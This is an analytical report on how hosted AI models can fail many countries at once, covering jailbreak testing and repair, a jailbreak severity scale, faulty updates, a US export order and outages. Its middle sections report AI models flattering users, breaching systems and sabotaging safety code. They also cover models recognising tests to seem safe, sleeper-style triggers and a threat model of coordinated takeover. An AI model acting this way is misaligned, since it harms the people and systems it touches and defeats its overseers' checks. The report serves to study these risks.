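AISI's result was less favorable for Anthropic. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, but they couldn't reliably get the model to complete one. Whether this was nearly a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works for many different requests, while Anthropic's system card defines it as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. According to CNAS, AISI had found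 a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours that April. AISI warned against using the time it spent on Fable 5 to compare models.

Outsiders also disagreed about how well the safeguards worked. 0DIN, a company that sells AI security services, reported that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. A hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got sensitive information from it, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no help with harmful cyber requests. These reports can all be true if the techniques that worked were used on other subjects or produced only mild answers. FAR.AI's test in July, which Anthropic did not run, is better evidence that Fable 5 was hard to break.

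Anthropic aimed for the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which would not be enough to stop a government willing to keep attacking for months.

### Repairing one model for everybody

A supplier that learns of a jailbreak in a hosted model can block it for every customer at once. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Changes to safeguards also slow attackers down. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, needed five days to adapt a jailbreak that worked on an earlier version of the filters to the final version.

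The new filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming for every customer. Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes an assessment that the reported prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. A supplier that blocks a technique may therefore slow software repair in many countries.

Customers of one supplier can also protect one another. Suppose an attacker sends the same hidden instructions to twenty countries, one after another, and there is a 20% chance each time that somebody notices and the supplier blocks the text for everyone. On average, the attack then gets through in about five countries. With twenty separate suppliers that share no warnings, it gets through in all twenty. But the warning comes too late if the attacker sends the instructions to every country at once. The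 supplier also needs to see the attack, which it can't do when an open-weight model runs on somebody else's computers.

Large suppliers can also afford more testing. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. But money alone doesn't ensure good defences. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, and its Gemini model was one of the two that were broken for under $300.

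Central repair also depends on someone reporting the attack and on the supplier acting. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading suppliers with any concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. It adds that suppliers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a repair. A customer in Chile may wait months for a repair that its supplier could make in a day.

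### A scale for severity

The dispute over Fable 5 exposed a lack of agreement on how serious a jailbreak has to be before a supplier or government should act. Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores added together determine the level:

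- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets and kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain it.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw. Assessors may not lower the final level, but they may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon.

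None of the four scores counts countries, users or suppliers. Breadth comes closest, since a technique that works on many targets can affect many countries. The option to raise the level for widely used software also accounts for reach indirectly. But the scale could give the same level to a jailbreak of one hosted model and to one that works on five suppliers' models and ten thousand downloaded copies. It might even give the second a lower level, because if other suppliers' jailbroken models count as tools that are already available, jailbreaking any one model adds less to what attackers can do.

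A supplier ranking jailbreaks of its own hosted model would learn more by measuring how many suppliers' models each one works on and how long a repair would take to reach every copy. Counting the countries affected would not help, because nearly all of these jailbreaks reach the same customers. The scale also leaves out poisoned training data, even though one such attack could affect the most countries.

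CNAS proposes four different measures: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it holds up over long tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. These don't count how many suppliers are affected either, but CNAS also wants US government agencies to test each reported jailbreak on models across the industry, which would show how far it transfers. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

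## One update that changes behaviour everywhere

A supplier can accidentally change a hosted model's behaviour in many countries through an ordinary update, without the attacker that a jailbreak requires. Updates are frequent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. How many customers a bad update reaches depends on which part of the service the supplier changed.

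### How a hosted model changes

New training changes a model's weights, but the new weights don't reach customers who have "pinned" an older version, meaning their software requests that version by name. When the supplier retires that version, every customer still using it has to switch by the same deadline.

Whoever runs an application writes the model's standing instructions, called the system prompt. When a supplier edits the system prompt in its own chatbot, everyone who uses the chatbot gets the change at once. The bank in Chile doesn't get it, because the bank's software firm writes its own system prompt.

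Pinning gives no protection against a changed filter, since filters are separate from the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first had a safeguard that made it less useful for building advanced AI, and that users could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic expected this to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Fortune reported, Anthropic began passing such requests visibly to an older model, and customers whose software calls the model directly now get a reason for the refusal. This change was deliberate and narrow, but it means that customers can't rely on a version's name alone to know how it will behave.

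The last part that can change is the serving software, which runs the model and picks each next word from the probabilities the model produces. A fault in this software can make answers worse even when the model's weights haven't changed, including for customers who pinned a specific version of the model.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented bad update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them to please them. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of how this happened.

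To update a ChatGPT model, OpenAI first trains a base model on ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts, a program scores the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Which signals OpenAI uses and how much each one counts largely determine how the finished model behaves.

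The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

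The new model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including those about behaviour. It also passed the safety tests, which mostly looked for harm that a malicious user could do. In a trial with a small number of ChatGPT users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said before release that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but no release test for sycophancy. The company gave the good test and trial results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

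OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. Most users therefore had the faulty model for about four days, partly corrected for the last day or two.

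A bigger trial would probably not have caught the fault. Users' approval had helped train the model to be agreeable, and the trial measured that same approval, so more flattery could make the results look better. Releasing an update to a few users first would have protected most of CrowdStrike's customers, but it doesn't help much if those users like the fault.

OpenAI made this change in ChatGPT, so software that had pinned a dated version of GPT-4o kept the old behaviour. A hospital's tool for summarising notes could have worked as before while a doctor in the same hospital, asking ChatGPT about a doubtful diagnosis, got a flattering answer. No one has counted the people harmed, and for most users the harm was probably slight. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy and to treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when other measurements look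 good.

### Grok, Claude and faults outside the weights

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced this to a weekend change in the system prompt, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. According to xAI's somewhat different explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update on the night of 7 July mistakenly restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. These instructions led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, however extreme, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In both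 accounts, a few lines of text were enough to change the model's behaviour, with no change to its weights.

The serving software caused the next case. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September of that year:

- From 5 August, the service sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to machines set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the service spread its load then raised the share to 16% at the worst point, on 31 August.
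- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some machines occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into computer code.
- A code change deployed in the same days exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software sometimes threw away the most probable next word before choosing one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

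Anthropic's tests missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company corrected the first fault on 4 September, a month after it began, and needed two more weeks to install the correction everywhere.

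Customers' exposure to the fault depended heavily on how they reached the model. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of machine. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18% through Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's. If Kenya's tax office and the Chilean bank had used the same Claude model through different clouds, they would have shared any flaws in its weights but hardly any of this fault.

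Claude Code had similar trouble in 2026. In March, Anthropic reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Three weeks later, a bug made the model forgetful. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. In April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of tests had found no problem with that line, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The changes did not affect customers whose software called the models directly.

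The harder a fault was to see, the longer it lasted. Grok's outbursts lasted 16 hours and GPT-4o's flattery about four days, while Anthropic took a month to correct the misdirected requests, which mostly made answers a little worse. None of these cases is known to have caused serious harm in a critical system, but they make it hard to believe that a supplier would quickly notice a slight change in how a model summarises allergies.

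### Small training changes with broad effects

Misaligned behaviour is more worrying than flattering people or losing track of a task, because the model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Several experiments have shown that a small amount of training on one narrow subject can cause misaligned behaviour across many others.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples mentioned ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. A later version of the study, published in *Nature*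 in 2026, reports rates as high as 50%.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure with or without that request, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly put a security hole in someone's program.

Other teams have since reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in open-weight models from three families, some with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it also occurs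 with reinforcement learning. They found that a pattern of internal activity linked to villainous characters in the training text grew stronger in the misaligned models. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

A model can learn to cheat during ordinary training, even if its supplier never knowingly trains it on sabotaged code. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave an experimental model documents describing ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems, then trained it on real tasks from Claude's development. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, as IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* recounts. When asked to help with code for safety research, it tried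 to weaken the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it worked on its own. The researchers prevented most of the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although it still cheated.

Filtering the training data would catch some of these problems, but only if the harmful part is visible, and it may not be. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything except numbers, then trained a second copy of the same model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another version, the first model was misaligned, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations,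 such as 666. The copy still gave misaligned answers in up to about a tenth of cases.

A short proof shows why this can happen, at least for one small step of training. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount t. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jt, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the student to imitate those outputs moves its weights in the direction s = JᵀJt. The overlap between the two changes is t·s = |Jt|², which can't be negative. Imitation therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and nearly always moves it closer, even if the inputs are only numbers and the change was about owls.

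The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because each then has its own J. In the experiments, traits did not pass between unrelated models either. Subliminal learning could therefore spread a fault through one supplier's products, or through national models adapted from the same open-weight model, but it should not affect a second supplier's model. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in open-weight models, but rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

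### One tendency in many places

Models in real use have also shown the same unwanted behaviour in unrelated settings. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

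On 18 July, the small model Haiku 4.5 submitted a police tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, indicating that it might have information. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

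Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that when an obstacle keeps Claude from finishing a task, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Because the same tendency produces very different results, a university with an intruder on its server and a police force with a false tip have no reason to suspect a common cause. Only Anthropic had the records of all the cases, and it found most of them in a review that began in July.

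This is good evidence that a tendency can appear in many settings, but little evidence of how often it does. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts reviewed. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring works reliably.

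More serious incidents occurred in tests of hacking skills. In September, Anthropic described four in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. A testing partner had set up all four exercises and told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password or key that one of those systems leaked to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

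In a separate AISI test with internet access deliberately switched on, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had permitted in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). However, in these runs the model had been told to attack something and its cyber safeguards were turned off. Cases this severe seem to be very rare outside such conditions. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew about.

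### From a bad update to a catastrophe

The most alarming version of the worry is that one update could cause a disaster in many countries at once. It requires all of the following:

1. An update gives a model a harmful aim.
2. The supplier's tests miss the aim.
3. The updated model reaches critical systems in many countries.
4. The model acts before anyone reverses the update.
5. The actions of its copies add up to a disaster that no single copy could cause.

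No known incident satisfies all five. GPT-4o's sycophancy got through testing and reached users around the world, but there was no harmful aim behind it. Mythos 5 did real damage that nobody had anticipated, but only in a single run of a test.

The experiments on emergent misalignment are the main reason to think that an update could instil a harmful aim by accident, but "aim" may be too strong a word for what they found. The model trained on insecure code still gave acceptable answers most of the time, and expressing a wish for AI to rule over humans in one conversation is very different from working towards it across thousands. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. It had already argued in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that its models had no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and in September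 it admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it later found. The objection that "aim" is too strong a word also doesn't apply if an insider or an intruder plants an aim on purpose, since they could make it as coherent as training allows.

Tests miss some ordinary faults, and they may miss a harmful aim more easily, because a capable model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests and then generally behaved unusually well, according to Futurism's *Out of Alignment*. If a model acts on a harmful aim in one out of 1,000 situations where it could, and the supplier runs 5,000 such tests, the chance that they all miss the aim is under 1%. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other 500 can reveal the aim, and the chance of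 missing it rises to about 61%.

The best reply is that suppliers don't rely on testing alone. Anthropic found that the filters it had built for Fable 5 would have blocked the three hacking incidents it studied in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have failed because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the whole exercise as simulated.

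An update can reach many countries in a day, as ChatGPT's did, but critical systems are harder to reach. A power company has good reason to pin its model to one version and test a new one before switching, and a defence ministry with a disconnected cloud may receive the update months later or not at all. Still, pinned versions eventually expire, and officials may also use the ordinary chatbot, so these precautions are more likely to delay a bad update than to prevent it.

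If copies of a model started to delete hospital records in twenty countries, the supplier would probably hear about it within hours and could restore the old version in about a day. Copies that did less harm could go unnoticed for longer. To do serious harm before being noticed, copies could wait for a shared signal, such as a date or a news event, and then act together. Betley and colleagues showed that this is technically possible. They trained one version of their model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared, and its misaligned answers also appeared only with that phrase. But the researchers planted that trigger deliberately, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary training mistake to come with one. Even a quick rollback would be too late for anything that can't be undone, such as a payment that has already left the country.

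Copies of a model don't need to communicate for their actions to add up, since the same weights tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. In one of the hacking incidents, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 did the same exercise, and all four attacked the same real company. The hospital, the tax office and the bank, however, give their copies different work and permissions, and a forged tax letter in Kenya doesn't make an allergy missing from a hospital record in Portugal any more dangerous. The premise is most plausible where many copies do the same job in connected systems, for example if banks in twenty countries let one model approve payments. Anthropic saw no attempt by any copy of Claude to coordinate with others, but each incident involved only one copy working alone, so there was little opportunity.

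If each premise had a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 1 in 100,000. At 50% each, it would be 1 in 32. Nobody can justify either set of numbers, and a coherent hidden aim, combined with the skill to pursue it, could raise most of them together. A model with both would be more likely to behave well in tests, wait for a good moment, and choose the same moment as its other copies. A model with only a bad habit would do these things only by luck. Much of the disagreement about the catastrophic argument therefore depends on whether training can produce a coherent aim by accident, which experiments so far have not shown.

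## Loss of service through outages and government orders

A hosted model can also fail in every country by becoming unavailable. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers. On 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within hours of each other, though nobody has confirmed a common cause.

### An order about foreigners that affected everyone

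Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Glasswing had begun in April with about 50 American members. A week before the June release, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026).

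According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the order followed a chance conversation. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other suppliers.

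On Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

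Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It was then 3 a.m. on Saturday in Portugal, so a hospital there that used Fable 5 would have lost it during the night shift. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered these organisations' foreign employees, so a Portuguese engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but a company in Portugal could not.

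The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable* reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 3:30 p.m. the next day. The interruption had lasted nearly 19 days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

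The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security, a journal of law and policy, noted at the time. Press reports suggest two concerns. One was the Amazon finding that, with the right prompts, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials believed this gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities.

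The other concern was who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on reporting by the Washington Post, write that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. This dispute may explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a way around Fable 5's safeguards matters little for a model that has fewer of them.

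Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every supplier would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

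Anthropic's later tests support its view of the jailbreak. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, attackers could get from other models whatever they lost when Fable 5 was blocked. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others can easily check the result. The tests address only this jailbreak, so they would not have reassured officials who feared that somebody would soon find a worse one or that Mythos was reaching the wrong companies.

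The legal argument matters more for other suppliers. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although under guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software was not an export. The licence requirement covered foreigners from every country, even though it was based partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

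If this reading of the law holds up, the US government can do the same to any hosted model from an American supplier. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he planned to send similar letters to other developers. They also asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities and how much warning Anthropic had received. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

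On 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would release its newest models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that government concerns forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 that month. A bank in Chile that used Anthropic and kept OpenAI as a backup would have had separate companies, models and perhaps clouds, but both suppliers were subject to the US government. However, delaying a new model is much less disruptive than withdrawing one already in use, because nobody depends on the new model yet.

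### What users abroad lost

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several politicians. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, made the strongest claim about harm when he said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe described AI as infrastructure that others can unplug. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight.

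Carns was right that British hospitals had lost access, since all users had. But having access to a model doesn't mean a hospital depended on it, and Nolan's article names no hospital where anything stopped working. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a peer asked whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security was a critical vulnerability. The minister replied mostly about investment in British AI. She later noted that the models were also unavailable in the United States, and she described no disrupted service.

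Critical systems probably lost little, mainly because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. A hospital that tests new models before using them on patients' notes would still have been testing it, and one that had already connected it to its records could have gone back to the model it used the week before. Herrera and Nolan report that even at Amazon, some employees complained that they had never had a chance to try Fable 5.

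Some companies probably had more trouble. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the order could particularly affect software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. Such software would have moved to Fable 5 without anyone choosing it, and its requests would then have failed unless it could switch back. The law firm also advised customers to check contracts, data rules and test requirements before sending work to Opus 4.8. Those checks might take a regulated company days or weeks. Companies have little reason to announce such problems, so the lack of public reports doesn't prove that there were few.

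Mythos was a more serious loss for those who had it. Its foreign users included organisations in healthcare, communications, power and water, which used it to scan their own systems for flaws, according to AAP's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*. Without it, anyone checking a power company's software for security flaws had to stop or use a weaker tool, and any flaws Mythos would have found stayed unfixed for longer. The loss would not have stopped a power station or a water pump, and any harm would come later and look like an ordinary break-in.

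On 16 June, Japan's Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama told reporters that Japan was still setting up an environment to test Mythos, so a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). She was more worried that releasing the models worldwide for three days might have increased the danger of attacks. The United States had not yet given Japan a precise explanation.

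Eight days later, Katayama announced that Google would make CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws in code and writes fixes, available to Japan's three largest banks, which already had a tool from OpenAI. According to the transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency, the banks also cared about not sending their source code abroad, and Google has data centres in Japan. Japan therefore had two alternatives while Mythos was still off, though Katayama did not say how well they performed compared with it.

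For most European banks and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the order mostly prolonged a wait for access to Mythos. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported on 16 June that Anthropic had not made it available to any European bank. Seers' *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reported that a few banks in Britain had it, mainly the British operations of American lenders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA was about to get access at the start of June.

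A bank without Mythos may still be worse off because others have it. If an American bank uses Mythos to find a security flaw in widely used software and fixes only its own copy, a British bank with the same software stays exposed. Both banks get the fix if the American bank reports the flaw to the software's maker. How much the British bank loses by waiting for Mythos therefore depends on whether the members of Glasswing share what they find.

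The June order is good evidence that one decision can remove a model from every country in an evening. The damage from such a removal is hard to judge from this case, because the order blocked a new model while older ones were still available. If the government had blocked every Anthropic model two years later, hospitals would have had to reassign more work, with fewer staff who remembered how to do it by hand.

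### "Trusted partners"

The shutdown came just before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Évian-les-Bains, France. Diplomats told Reuters that delegates at the opening dinner discussed, mainly with Lutnick, an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The exemption appealed to the other G7 countries because they could use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

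Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that French president Emmanuel Macron called for wider access to Mythos, arguing that Europe needed such tools to protect critical infrastructure. The next day, at a meeting with Macron, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged leaders and executives to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules. Diplomats had not expected the summit to issue a statement on the exemption.

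The phrase "trusted partners" appeared again in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported from a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Allied governments had discussed the idea as a way to gain access themselves, but it was first used to restore access for American companies.

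Foreign access then resumed case by case. In early July, the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, although it already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI. By 14 July, Anthropic had begun giving organisations outside the United States access to Mythos 5. The week before, however, the head of one of Britain's largest banks had said that big British lenders still had no date for access. According to Axios, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

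Cooperating with Washington on other parts of the supply chain did not guarantee allies access to the models. The restrictions were still in place in late June, when the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on securing the supply of chips and minerals. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates official, told Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls so that the countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

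Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the order damaged the government's own plan to sell American AI abroad. Kerry was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led European customers to look for other suppliers. Their distrust lasted for years, even after the government published more about its surveillance and added safeguards. Kerry counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. Many of these projects must predate June, so the number does not measure the reaction to the order.

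Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, so American companies lost Fable 5 too and had a reason to complain, which may have helped the foreign users. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. A supplier that can check nationality could comply with the next order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would then have much less reason to object, and the order might last longer.

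### Three services fail on 3 September

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT come from three competing companies, so their failures on 3 September looked like the kind of event that a second supplier is supposed to prevent. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computing power in Memphis, Tennessee, from Grok's owner, so a power cut or network fault there could interrupt both services, even though the companies train their own models.

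Nobody has confirmed that Memphis or anything else was a common cause of the three failures. A correction by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, shows how easily people assume a shared cause when failures come close together. The assumption is tempting here because the rental arrangement does link two of the three services. But that link shows only that a fault in Memphis could have affected both, and it doesn't explain ChatGPT's failure.

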